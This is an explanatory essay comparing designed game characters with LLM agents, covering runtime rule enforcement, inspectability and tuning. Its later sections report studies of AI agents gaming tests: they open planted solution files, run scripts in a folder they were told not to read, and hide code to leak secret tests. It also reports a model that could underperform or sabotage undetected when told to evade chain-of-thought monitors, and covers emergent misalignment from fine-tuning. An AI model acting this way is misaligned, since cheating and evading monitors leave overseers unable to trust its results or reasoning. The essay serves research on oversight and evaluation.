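AgentSpec reduced violations by about 30% overall, far less than its own tests would suggest. On Toolathlon, two of the four models broke more rules with it than without it. He and colleagues set up these runs themselves, and AgentSpec's developers might have written better rules for it. But the tasks also differ from those in the earlier tests, because many of the policies concern several calls at once. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that typical rules for agents inspect only the call about to run and perhaps one fact recorded earlier. Such a rule can block a payment above a certain amount but can't enforce a policy that depends on a longer history.

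Soteria's rules can refer to the whole record of calls. One airline policy forbids cancelling a reservation unless the agent has first confirmed that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

∀c ∈ Cancel, ∃c′ ∈ CheckNotFlown : c′ ≺ c, c′.id = c.id, c′.result = true

Under this rule, every cancellation must come after a check on the same reservation that returned "true". When the model issues a cancellation call, the software adds the call to the record, tests whether the record would still satisfy the rule, and blocks the call if it wouldn't.

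Soteria's zero violations are less surprising than they look, because the researchers scored violations with the same rules that the software enforces. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A test on the airline tasks, in which they added Soteria's parts one at a time, is more informative. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unchecked plan led to 13 violations and a fully developed planning system led to 12. With Gemini 3 Flash, they led to 27 and 22. Violations fell to zero with both models only when the researchers added the check before each call. Without that check, the model could depart from the plan, so the plan worked as advice and not as a constraint.

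It is less clear whether such checks help agents finish their tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on a call's inputs and on the state of a database can raise task success, because some wrong actions damage the records so badly that the agent can't recover. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own checks on tau2-bench, the benchmark that contains the airline and retail tasks. Fixed checks do at least seem to take little computation. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into fixed checks (14 in one version for airline tasks) and compares them with a language model that judges each decision. Task success didn't differ significantly, but the judge required 347 model calls and the fixed checks required none.

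### Limits that leave nothing to do

Isla warns that a designer can create a style so restrictive that the character seems to act at random, or one that doesn't allow any behavior at all. The second kind constrains the character as much as possible and makes it useless. Bungie therefore usually had designers choose from a small library of styles, all approved by both the lead designer and the AI programmer, instead of writing a new one for each fight.

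Rules can block every action that would complete an agent's task. In a game, the result is a soldier who stands around. An agent, however, might already have cancelled a customer's old flight when a rule blocks the new booking, and stopping there leaves the customer worse off than if the agent had never started. Stopping can also be the failure itself, as in two of AgentSpec's eight driving scenarios, which involve a car that stops or gets stuck behind an obstacle. One of the rules that a language model wrote made the car brake suddenly for anything within five meters.

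Soteria's prover looks for such dead ends before the agent makes its first call. At each step of a plan, it checks that the conditions on the possible next steps cover every case. A plan passes if it cancels bookings up to 24 hours old and refuses older ones. If the plan refused only bookings more than 25 hours old, a booking made 24 and a half hours ago would have no next step, and the prover would reject the plan.

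A blocked agent is also more likely to comply if it is told why it was blocked. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules on coding agents, such as running the tests before committing a change to the shared code. The agent went on to comply after 31.4% of detected violations when the system gave only a generic refusal, and after 97.7% when the refusal also explained the rule and what to do first.

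### Tools that can do almost anything

A permission list with a single entry hardly limits an agent if that entry is a command line, which passes typed instructions to the computer's operating system. Through it, the agent can start any program it has access to and write new ones. The action lists in *F.E.A.R.* were informative because each action had a narrow, known effect, such as reload, which loads a weapon, whereas nobody could list everything a command line can do.

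Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an assistant that organizes a user's files, such as by moving all the tax documents into one folder. With a full command line, the assistant could in principle do every such task, but it might delete many files by mistake even if nobody attacked it. A fixed set of prepared commands would be safe against planted instructions, but it would shift most of the work to the people who prepare the commands and lose most of the benefit of a model that can search for files by meaning. As a middle course, the model could commit to a few ordinary commands for each task, but commands that look harmless can do damage in combination. For example, an assistant that can only find and move files could still put private documents somewhere public.

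The design they prefer doesn't give general power to any model that reads the files. A separate model looks at each file and may only return yes, no, or a category from a fixed list. The main model acts on these answers without seeing the contents, so a malicious file can affect only what happens to that file. This works because the possible answers are few enough to list, but some tasks can't be divided up this way.

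Checking each command against rules doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects and had an agent produce 190 sequences of actions, 114 of which broke a rule. Three systems that checked only the agent's tool calls detected 34% to 40% of the violations, while ActPlane, which monitors what happens inside the operating system, detected 77.2%. All the systems did about equally well when the call itself was the forbidden action. The systems that checked only calls did worse when the forbidden effect happened inside a program the call had started, and they caught almost nothing in the least visible of these cases. The researchers deliberately included many indirect violations, so the percentages don't show how often agents cause them in ordinary use.

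Even writing the rules can be hard. The same researchers studied the instruction files of 64 projects and found 1,127 policies that software could check by watching files and commands. Only 26.4% spelled out everything needed for the check. "Never push to main directly" is complete, but checking "Run the full test suite before committing" requires knowing which command runs that project's tests. *F.E.A.R.*'s programmers didn't have this problem because they had written both the actions and the world in which they took place.

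### What a repertoire limit guarantees

When code outside the model enforces a permission list, a tool that isn't on the list won't run, no matter what text the model produces. A developer can rely on this without predicting the model's behavior or trusting its training. But to rule out a harmful effect, the developer also has to know what every permitted tool can do. That is feasible for a tool that looks up an order and close to impossible for a command line.

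The list also has to be the right one. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system of fixed security rules for agents, points out that rules can give the same answer every time and still be wrong or incomplete. Soteria's developers went through each policy clause by clause and still had to repair some of their rules after seeing the results.

An agent restricted to a list of actions can still surprise its developers. Characters in *F.E.A.R.* turned their heads to watch grenades land at a safe distance, which Orkin and his colleagues hadn't planned. The characters were too far away for fleeing or flinching to apply, so the planner chose an action that the developers had written for suspicious noises. Orkin welcomed the result, which was harmless because looking at something can't do much damage in any situation. Sending an email is also a single action, but the damage it can do depends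 on the recipient and the text, which a list of permitted tools doesn't restrict.

Limiting an agent's repertoire also can't make it do something. One Toolathlon policy requires an agent to read back any file it writes and confirm the result. A check before each call can block a write, but it can't make the agent read the file afterwards. Soteria deals with this by verifying that every successful path through the plan includes the reading step, and by checking for unmet obligations when the agent finishes. Developers who need an agent to take a particular step therefore have to constrain the sequence of its actions as well as its repertoire.

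## What it means for an agent to be inspectable and tunable

An agent that takes only permitted actions can still choose badly, for instance by emailing the right file to the wrong person. Its developer then has to find out why and fix the mistake without changing the rest of the agent's behavior. According to the argument's second premise, authored behavior makes both jobs easier because developers can inspect and tune it.

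### Legible characters and inspectable characters

Isla lists several problems that complexity causes in game AI, and two of them are about understanding a character. The one he calls "transparency" concerns the player, who should be able to guess a character's internal state and explain and predict its actions. In *Halo 2*, for instance, he wanted players to think that an enemy ran away because the player's sword scared it, then turned to fight because it had nowhere to run. The problem he calls "mental bandwidth" concerns the developers, who lose control of a system once they can no longer reason about what is going on in it.

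A character is legible if an onlooker can guess its intentions, even if the onlooker is wrong about how it works. It is inspectable if a developer can trace why it chose an action.

The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* were legible partly because they talked. The last survivor of a squad says he needs reinforcements. Orkin and his colleagues never wrote a mechanism for calling any, but the player soon meets more enemies and assumes the soldier called them. One player wrote on a forum that the soldiers give each other orders and "actually DO what they're told!" In fact, the software selected the squad's actions first and then selected lines to match.

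Another of the soldiers' lines is accurate. When a soldier who stays put under fire shouts "I've got nowhere to go!", the AI has found no better position for him. A player who hears both lines can't tell which one reflects what the AI is doing.

Other studios also use short spoken lines, known as barks. Developers told Jacob and colleagues that barks make a character easier to read and can make a character with simple decisions seem to reason in complex ways.

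Developers need different tools to inspect a character. In *Halo 2*, a programmer could add a special impulse to a priority list. This impulse never started a behavior, but it wrote to a log whenever the program reached it, which showed how far down the list the program had gone.

This works only when the logic is in the list. One designer at a big-budget studio described a behavior tree with most of the important logic inside blocks of code that designers couldn't see into. The designer could reorder the blocks but had to ask an engineer for nearly everything else. People had written every part of that tree, so authored behavior isn't automatically inspectable by the person who has to adjust it.

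### Tests of stated reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text might work like the log in *Halo 2* or like the soldiers' lines in *F.E.A.R.* *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines it as faithful if it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts reasoning that is part of the model's computation with reasoning that mainly rationalizes the result.

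The soldiers' lines came after the decision and couldn't affect it. A chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model generates it first and then receives it as input. But the model might also have been likely to give that answer from the start and produced reasoning to fit it.

Researchers can test this by giving a model a known reason to change its answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 498 multiple-choice questions:

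1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that favors a randomly chosen wrong option. The hint may say that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, or that C comes from an answer key obtained without authorization.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the reasoning and judges whether it relies on the hint or at most mentions it.

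Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the judge found an acknowledgment of the hint's influence in the reasoning for 7,161 of them (69.7%). In the rest, a developer reading the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly.

These percentages depend a good deal on how one measures acknowledgment. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a different ranking of the hint types.

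| What the hint offered | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

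The two methods' results differ most in the cases involving the professor. A model might write that a professor favors C and then argue for C on other grounds. The phrase search would count that as an acknowledgment, but a judge asked whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion might not.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may repeat a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Its experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The objection makes any single percentage less meaningful, but a developer who wants to know why an answer changed still needs the reasoning to mention the cause.

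Using a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A developer who reads only the summary an agent gives its user at the end of a task may therefore have much worse evidence than one who reads the reasoning that came before it.

### Stated reasoning in agents

Unlike exam questions, an agent's work involves decisions that lead to further decisions. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested agents in a poker simulator that has a reference action for every decision. The study separates the link between reasoning and stated decision from the link between stated decision and action. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision in 0.7% of cases and DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4%.

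The agents were less reliable at drawing conclusions from their own reasoning. About a third of Haiku's interpretable errors there came from misapplying a rule it had just stated, and 99.5% of these mistakes were on the cautious side, as when a player folds a hand despite having a rule to play it.

The rate at which agents acted against a stated decision was low only when the agent put its decision inside a marked tag. When software extracted the decision from ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch rose to 22–26%, mostly because the software misread the text. Developers can avoid this problem by having an agent record each decision in a fixed field. Even then, a match between reasoning and action doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the action.

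*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests for causes more directly. In one experiment, the researchers told an agent whether a file was locked, then told it that the lock's status had changed. When the small model Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, it moved the file in 17 cases where the file was now locked and 4 where it was now unlocked, which suggests that the model was relying on the outdated information. When it reasoned first, the counts were 4 and 37. The researchers also replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning that contradicted the history, and its action appeared to follow the replacement.

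An agent's reasoning can affect what it does and still leave out what shaped the reasoning. A developer can learn from the reasoning but can't treat it as a full list of the causes of the agent's behavior.

Readers also misjudge how the steps of a reasoning text depend on each other. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes an experiment that removed each earlier step in turn and had the model regenerate a later step to see whether it changed. People who read the same texts systematically misidentified which earlier steps mattered to the later ones. A chain of thought is probably more legible than inspectable, because it reads like a person's explanation.

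### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

How much developers can learn from a chain of thought may also change from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor reading the model's reasoning was less able to detect misbehavior. The model's system card, a longer safety document, called the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

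According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra conceals its reasons in everyday use. The company saw no evidence that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought.

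Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without writing text. Fortune also reported that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

A priority list in *Halo 2* stayed readable for as long as the developers kept it. But a team that relies on reading a model's chain of thought has to check after every upgrade that it is still readable, because that depends on how another company trained and designed the model.

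### What a workflow's trace shows

Workflows partly avoid this problem because ordinary code records each step. Suppose someone asks the passport workflow for Alice's passport and receives Alicia's. The trace might show that the model extracted "Alicia" from the message, and that the code then searched for Alicia and fetched the document for the employee number it found. A developer can see from this that the extraction step failed and the other two worked.

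The trace doesn't show why the model wrote "Alicia". A behavior tree with a language model inside one node has the same limitation. If the model answers that a user wants to end the conversation, the developer can trace the goodbye message back through the tree to that answer, but can't see how the model reached it from the user's words.

Good records can still reveal some causes. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, recommends tracking which tool the agent selected, what inputs it passed, what the tool returned, and how the result affected later steps. It also covers systems that record where each input came from. If an assistant emails a schedule to a stranger, a record like this could show that the address came from a calendar entry, not the user. The developer would then have good reason to suspect a planted instruction without relying on the model's explanation.

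The developer can look for causes inside the model's own step by experimenting. The message about Alice might have ended with the signature of a colleague named Alicia. If the model extracts the wrong name in 18 of 20 runs with the signature and in 1 of 20 without it, the signature is very likely the cause. Young's hints work the same way. A workflow makes the experiment easier because each step has a short, separate input, whereas an agent's tenth decision may depend on everything it has read so far. But someone still has to guess what to vary and run the step 40 times. With Alma's pizza and pie, the developer only had to compare 9.0 with 8.0.

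### How developers oversee coding agents

Having a record doesn't mean that anyone reads it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. They found four kinds of oversight:

- setting limits and writing standing instructions before a task
- planning the task together with the agent
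- watching the agent while it works
- reviewing what it produced

The developers talked most about the final review and rarely watched an agent at work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning. One said he looked only at the plan and the result and didn't care what the agent did in between. Another estimated that 10% of the time an agent is wrong about why it did something, and said its confident tone hides these errors.

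They relied on shortcuts instead. Many treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed changes for anything odd and tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

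Treating an agent's plan as an accurate account is risky because the agent can depart from it, as agents did in the airline tests of Soteria. Tests are better evidence because they check what the code does, but they cover only the cases someone thought of and don't show why the agent wrote the code as it did.

These shortcuts aren't necessarily careless. The developers usually gave agents small tasks, which left little to watch, and some read every line before it went into an important product. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the interviews can't show how common each habit is. But the interviews suggest that the developers were limited more by their attention than by the information they could get about their agents. A longer trace doesn't solve that problem, which is the same concern Isla had about mental bandwidth in *Halo 2*.

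### How local an edit is

Once a developer knows what went wrong, they can start tuning. A behavior is tunable if small edits to it are local, meaning that their effects stay close to what the developer intended. A developer can measure how local an edit is by running the same test cases before and after it and comparing the results.

Suppose a developer has 200 test cases for a customer service agent and edits the agent to ask for an order number before discussing a refund. The edit should change the results of 10 cases, but it changes 14. If those 14 include all 10 intended cases, the edit had four side effects, or about 2.1% of the 190 cases that should have stayed the same. If they include only nine of the intended cases, it had five side effects and one miss.

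A language model can produce different outputs from the same input, which makes an edit's side effects harder to count. If three cases differ between two runs of the unedited agent, some of the four apparent side effects may be due to chance, so the developer has to run both versions several times.

If none of the 190 cases changed, and they are a random sample of the agent's other work, the true rate of side effects could still be as high as about 1.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day could make up to about 160 unintended changes daily.

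### Locality in games

Authored characters can be hard to tune too. *Halo 2*'s programmers usually gave each behavior three to five numbers for designers to adjust. With three numbers each, about 115 behaviors and about 30 types of character, Isla calculates, the team would have had to maintain

3 × 115 × 30 = 10,350

different numbers. When an enemy felt wrong, it would have been very hard to tell which of them was responsible. The developers in Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann's interviews had similar trouble with large utility systems.

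Bungie reduced the burden through inheritance. Each type of character has a file with blocks of numbers for things like combat and self-preservation. If a block is missing, the game looks for it in the file of a "parent" character, then in that character's parent, and so on up to a generic character with reasonable values for everything. For example, the white elite, an alien soldier, is a tougher and more aggressive version of the red elite. Its file needs only the blocks for fighting and vitality, and it inherits the rest from the red elite.

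Inheritance also determines which character types an edit affects. A change to the white elite's fighting block affects white elites and any types that inherit the block from them. A change to the red elite's self-preservation block affects both red and white elites. A change to a block in the generic character affects every type that hasn't replaced that block. The designer can work out which types will change from the files before running the game.

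The design of *No One Lives Forever 2* gave developers no single place to make a change, so to have characters turn on lights, they had to edit every goal's state machine. Orkin calls this a headache and a risky thing to do so late in development. With the planner from *F.E.A.R.*, they could have covered every goal that involves walking by adding a light-switching action and a precondition that a room be lit before a character walks into it.

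That hypothetical edit would take a few lines but change behavior throughout the game. It would still be local in the relevant sense, because the designers wanted the change everywhere. It could also have side effects. If the rat used the same walking action but had no action for switching on lights, the planner would find no way for it to enter a dark room, and the rat would stop at the door. A programmer could foresee this bug by comparing the rat's actions with the new precondition.

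### Prompt edits and model upgrades

The easiest way to tune an agent is to edit its prompt. A sentence added to the agent's standing instructions becomes part of the input to every later decision, so it may affect more than the ten refund cases. A workflow limits an edit's effects somewhat better. An edit to the passport workflow's extraction prompt can't change the code that fetches documents, though if it changes the extracted name, the code will fetch a different document. The effects of a rule outside the model are even more limited, because the rule does nothing until its trigger occurs.

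There seems to be little controlled evidence on how local the effects of prompt edits are in practice. As indirect evidence, developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues said that after asking an agent to fix one problem in its code, they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere. One found that correcting an agent mid-task didn't get it back on track, so he would stop it, edit the prompt and start over. These requests were to repair one piece of work, not to change standing instructions, but in both cases the developer can't tell from the wording what else will change.

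Replacing the model can change every decision the agent makes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the success rate in resisting instructions planted in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures to about one eighteenth of the earlier rate. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol. But the upgrade also made the reasoning harder to monitor. A team that wanted only the better resistance to planted instructions would have had to accept and test for the other changes too, even if most were improvements.

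### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They can choose every example and still change behavior they didn't mean to change. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on narrow material can make a model misaligned on unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code may give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code.

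*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial data. The researchers then tried to correct the damage with two methods of steering. Steering means adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, in this case in a direction associated with honesty.

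| Version of the model | Misaligned rate | Mean alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 40.7 | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| With the first steering method | 24.2 | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| With the second steering method | 20.8 | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering didn't return the model to its earlier state. It raised honesty well above the original level but left the misaligned rate above 20. A *Halo 2* designer who regretted an edit could put the old number back. A team that has kept the original model can also go back to it, but loses the benefit of the fine-tuning.

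The researchers chose bad financial examples in order to cause this problem, and not every fine-tuned model goes wrong this way. The result still shows that a developer can't tell from the subject of the training examples how far a change will spread.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the change narrow by varying the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. They also compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and found that the changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on the evaluation prompts. This fits the view that a model has no separate blocks like *Halo 2*'s that would let a developer change its financial advice and leave everything else alone.

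The damage was also uneven, so a handful of test questions could easily miss it. But Zhang and colleagues found that they could use a model's internal activity on the evaluation questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If that holds for other models and tasks, developers may be able to forecast some side effects before they train, though only for questions they have thought to include.

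## Why less than optimal behavior can be the aim

A developer can aim for "less than optimal" behavior in three senses. The developer may make a character less skilled than it could be, have it pursue something other than victory, or keep a program from maximizing the score it was given because that score is an imperfect measure of what people want.

### Enemies that make useful mistakes

In a 2008 talk about the *Halo* games, Isla distinguished between mistakes that spoil a game and mistakes that improve it. *In-Depth*, a report on the talk (Kumar, 2008), lists running into walls and standing on top of one another among the bad mistakes. The good ones, which the report's introduction calls "smart mistakes", give the player an opening. For example, a large enemy called the Hunter takes a long time to recover when its close-range attack misses, so the player can get around its side.

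The mistakes Isla found most interesting come from false beliefs. Each enemy has its own record of where its targets are, and the record can be wrong. If the player slips away unseen, the enemy acts as if the player were still where it last saw them. The *Halo 2* team built levels with plenty of cover so players could take advantage of this.

Isla still wanted cunning and formidable enemies, because they are more fun to beat. The Hunter is therefore vulnerable at one particular moment and dangerous the rest of the time.

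Few agents should be less skilled on purpose. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight gains nothing if it picks the wrong date, even if she has a fair chance of spotting the mistake. An agent that plays the opponent in a training exercise might be an exception, but it closely resembles a game character.

### Pursuing something other than victory

The AI in the original *Warcraft*, a 1994 strategy game, had an objective other than winning. According to Dill, the AI in the game's scenarios waited for a fixed time and then created attackers just outside the area the player's units could see. It kept creating them until they had nearly overwhelmed the player's defenses, then stopped, and the player could defeat the remaining attackers and win. Dill says he confirmed this account with Bob Fitch, who led AI for the strategy games at Blizzard, the game's developer.

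This is a terrible way to try to win, because the program gives up just before it would succeed. But if the aim is a battle that pushes players to their limit and ends in their victory, it is hard to see how a more sophisticated program could do much better. It also works for both good and bad players, but only if they don't know about it.

A tutoring agent that gives hints instead of answers is similar. It would do badly if its developers measured how quickly students finish their homework, and better if they measured what students remember a month later. In this second sense, behavior is "less than optimal" only by the wrong measure. The developers should change the measure, and they have no reason to make the agent do worse on the new one.

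### Objectives that leave things out

Choosing a better objective helps only if someone can write it down, and Dill objected to optimization in games because nobody can write a function for "fun". *Warcraft*'s developers instead used a rule about nearly overwhelmed defenses, and they could play the game to see whether the battles were exciting. A learning algorithm told to maximize the time a player's defenses spend close to collapse might have produced a siege that never ends.

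The time spent close to collapse would be a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes the gap between the two with a simple equation:

U*(a) = U(a) + I(a)

Here U*(a) is how good action a really is, U(a) is the score the designer wrote down, and I(a) is everything the designer left implicit. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, U was the number of points, and finishing the race was part of I. A program trained to maximize U drove in a small circle, hitting the same boost again and again, and never finished.

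Agents receive objectives with the same kind of gap. A user who asks an agent to make a program pass its tests probably doesn't tell the agent not to delete them. Much of the training of coding agents also relies on tests. The agent gets a copy of a software project and a bug description, and earns a reward if its fix passes tests it can't see. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, points out that such a reward only partly specifies the objective, so training reinforces anything that passes, including looking up the answer instead of working it out.

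The parallel with games isn't exact, because tests probably measure what people want from code much better than any formula measures fun. Maximizing a test score can therefore be more useful than maximizing a "fun" score. But a coding agent may look for gaps in the tests, and often nobody watches it work as closely as a designer watches a character during playtesting.

### Agents that exploit their scores

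Gui gave nine models hard problems from three large software projects, after removing later versions of the code that contained the answers. Nearly every model still searched for the answers, though such searches were rare on easier problems. Some of the searches Gui counts, such as listing the installed software, can also have innocent purposes, so it is debatable exactly which searches should count.

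Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoided some of this ambiguity by planting the answers. They took 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line and gave each one a folder containing the reference solution, the tests and a note explaining what the files were for. Software recorded whenever an agent opened the solution or tests, so nobody had to judge the agent's intentions from its reasoning.

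The researchers ran each task with five versions of the prompt. The table shows how often each model opened at least one of the planted files.

| Model | No added instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using leaked information | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
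| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column is the weakest evidence of misbehavior, because nobody had told the agents not to look. On one task, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, since a developer can ask an agent not to exploit loopholes but usually doesn't know which loopholes exist. Four of the models opened the files in 12% to 25% of those runs, and Gemini opened them more often than it did with no warning.

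Specific prohibitions worked much better, but they can still fail. In one case, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of a folder. After running the scripts in that folder, it reasoned that the instruction banned reading the files but didn't mention running them. A person would probably have understood that both were off limits.

How often models exploit a score depends a good deal on the test, so no single percentage can describe how prone a model is to cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers somewhat older models, the rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Roth and colleagues gave four of their five models two other tests. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in one test and on at most 2% of the tasks in the other.

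When a model exploits flaws in a test, it can also be hard to tell how capable the model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

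The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold, but it notes that the prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

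### Optimizing a proxy less hard

A developer can fix an unreliable score, as METR does by marking cheating as failure. This works for the exploits people detect. The developer can also make the program optimize less strongly for the score, which is the third sense of "less than optimal".

Aiming for less than optimal behavior can help because of what economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction is often someone who overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to a common method called best-of-N, in which a model produces N candidate answers and a program picks the one with the highest score. As N grows, the winning answer is more likely to have a score that overstates its quality. True quality may rise at first and then fall while the score keeps rising. Khalaf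 and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold. Their mathematics also allows for quality to rise throughout, so more optimization isn't always harmful.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot. At each decision, a model proposed N movements, and a physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers added errors to the scoring simulator but not to the simulated world the robot moved in.

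More search still helped a little on average across 60 tasks and three kinds of error. Raising the number of candidates from 1 to 75 increased the share of runs the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the scores were accurate. But in one group of tasks that tested safety around people, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% when the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, and the share of runs with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose this group because it showed the effect clearly, so it isn't typical.

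They also tried a filter that removed every movement the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, but it couldn't catch dangers the simulator failed to predict. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, the number of decisions in which an unsafe movement got through the filter and was chosen rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

The program did somewhat better when it chose movements at random, with higher-scoring movements more likely, than when it always took the top one. For one kind of error, a moderate amount of randomness raised the rate of safe completion with 75 candidates from 47.8% to 52.2%. For noisy object positions, the best setting gained only 1.3 percentage points. Too much randomness removed most of the benefit of scoring.

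### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more formal way to limit optimization, which she called quantilization, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer chooses an action as follows:

1. It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some process that people trust. This could be how likely a careful human trader is to make each trade.
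2. It ranks the actions by their score on the proxy objective.
3. It keeps the best fraction q of the base distribution, so if q is 0.01, the actions it keeps have a total base probability of 1%.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base. As q approaches zero, it comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring action the base could produce.

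This procedure limits the harm that can come from flaws in the score. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions that it keeps have a total base probability of q, so their probabilities have to grow by a factor of 1/q to add up to 1. Every other action gets a probability of zero. (An action right at the cutoff may get something in between.) Therefore, for every action,

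Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. Suppose that c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a)

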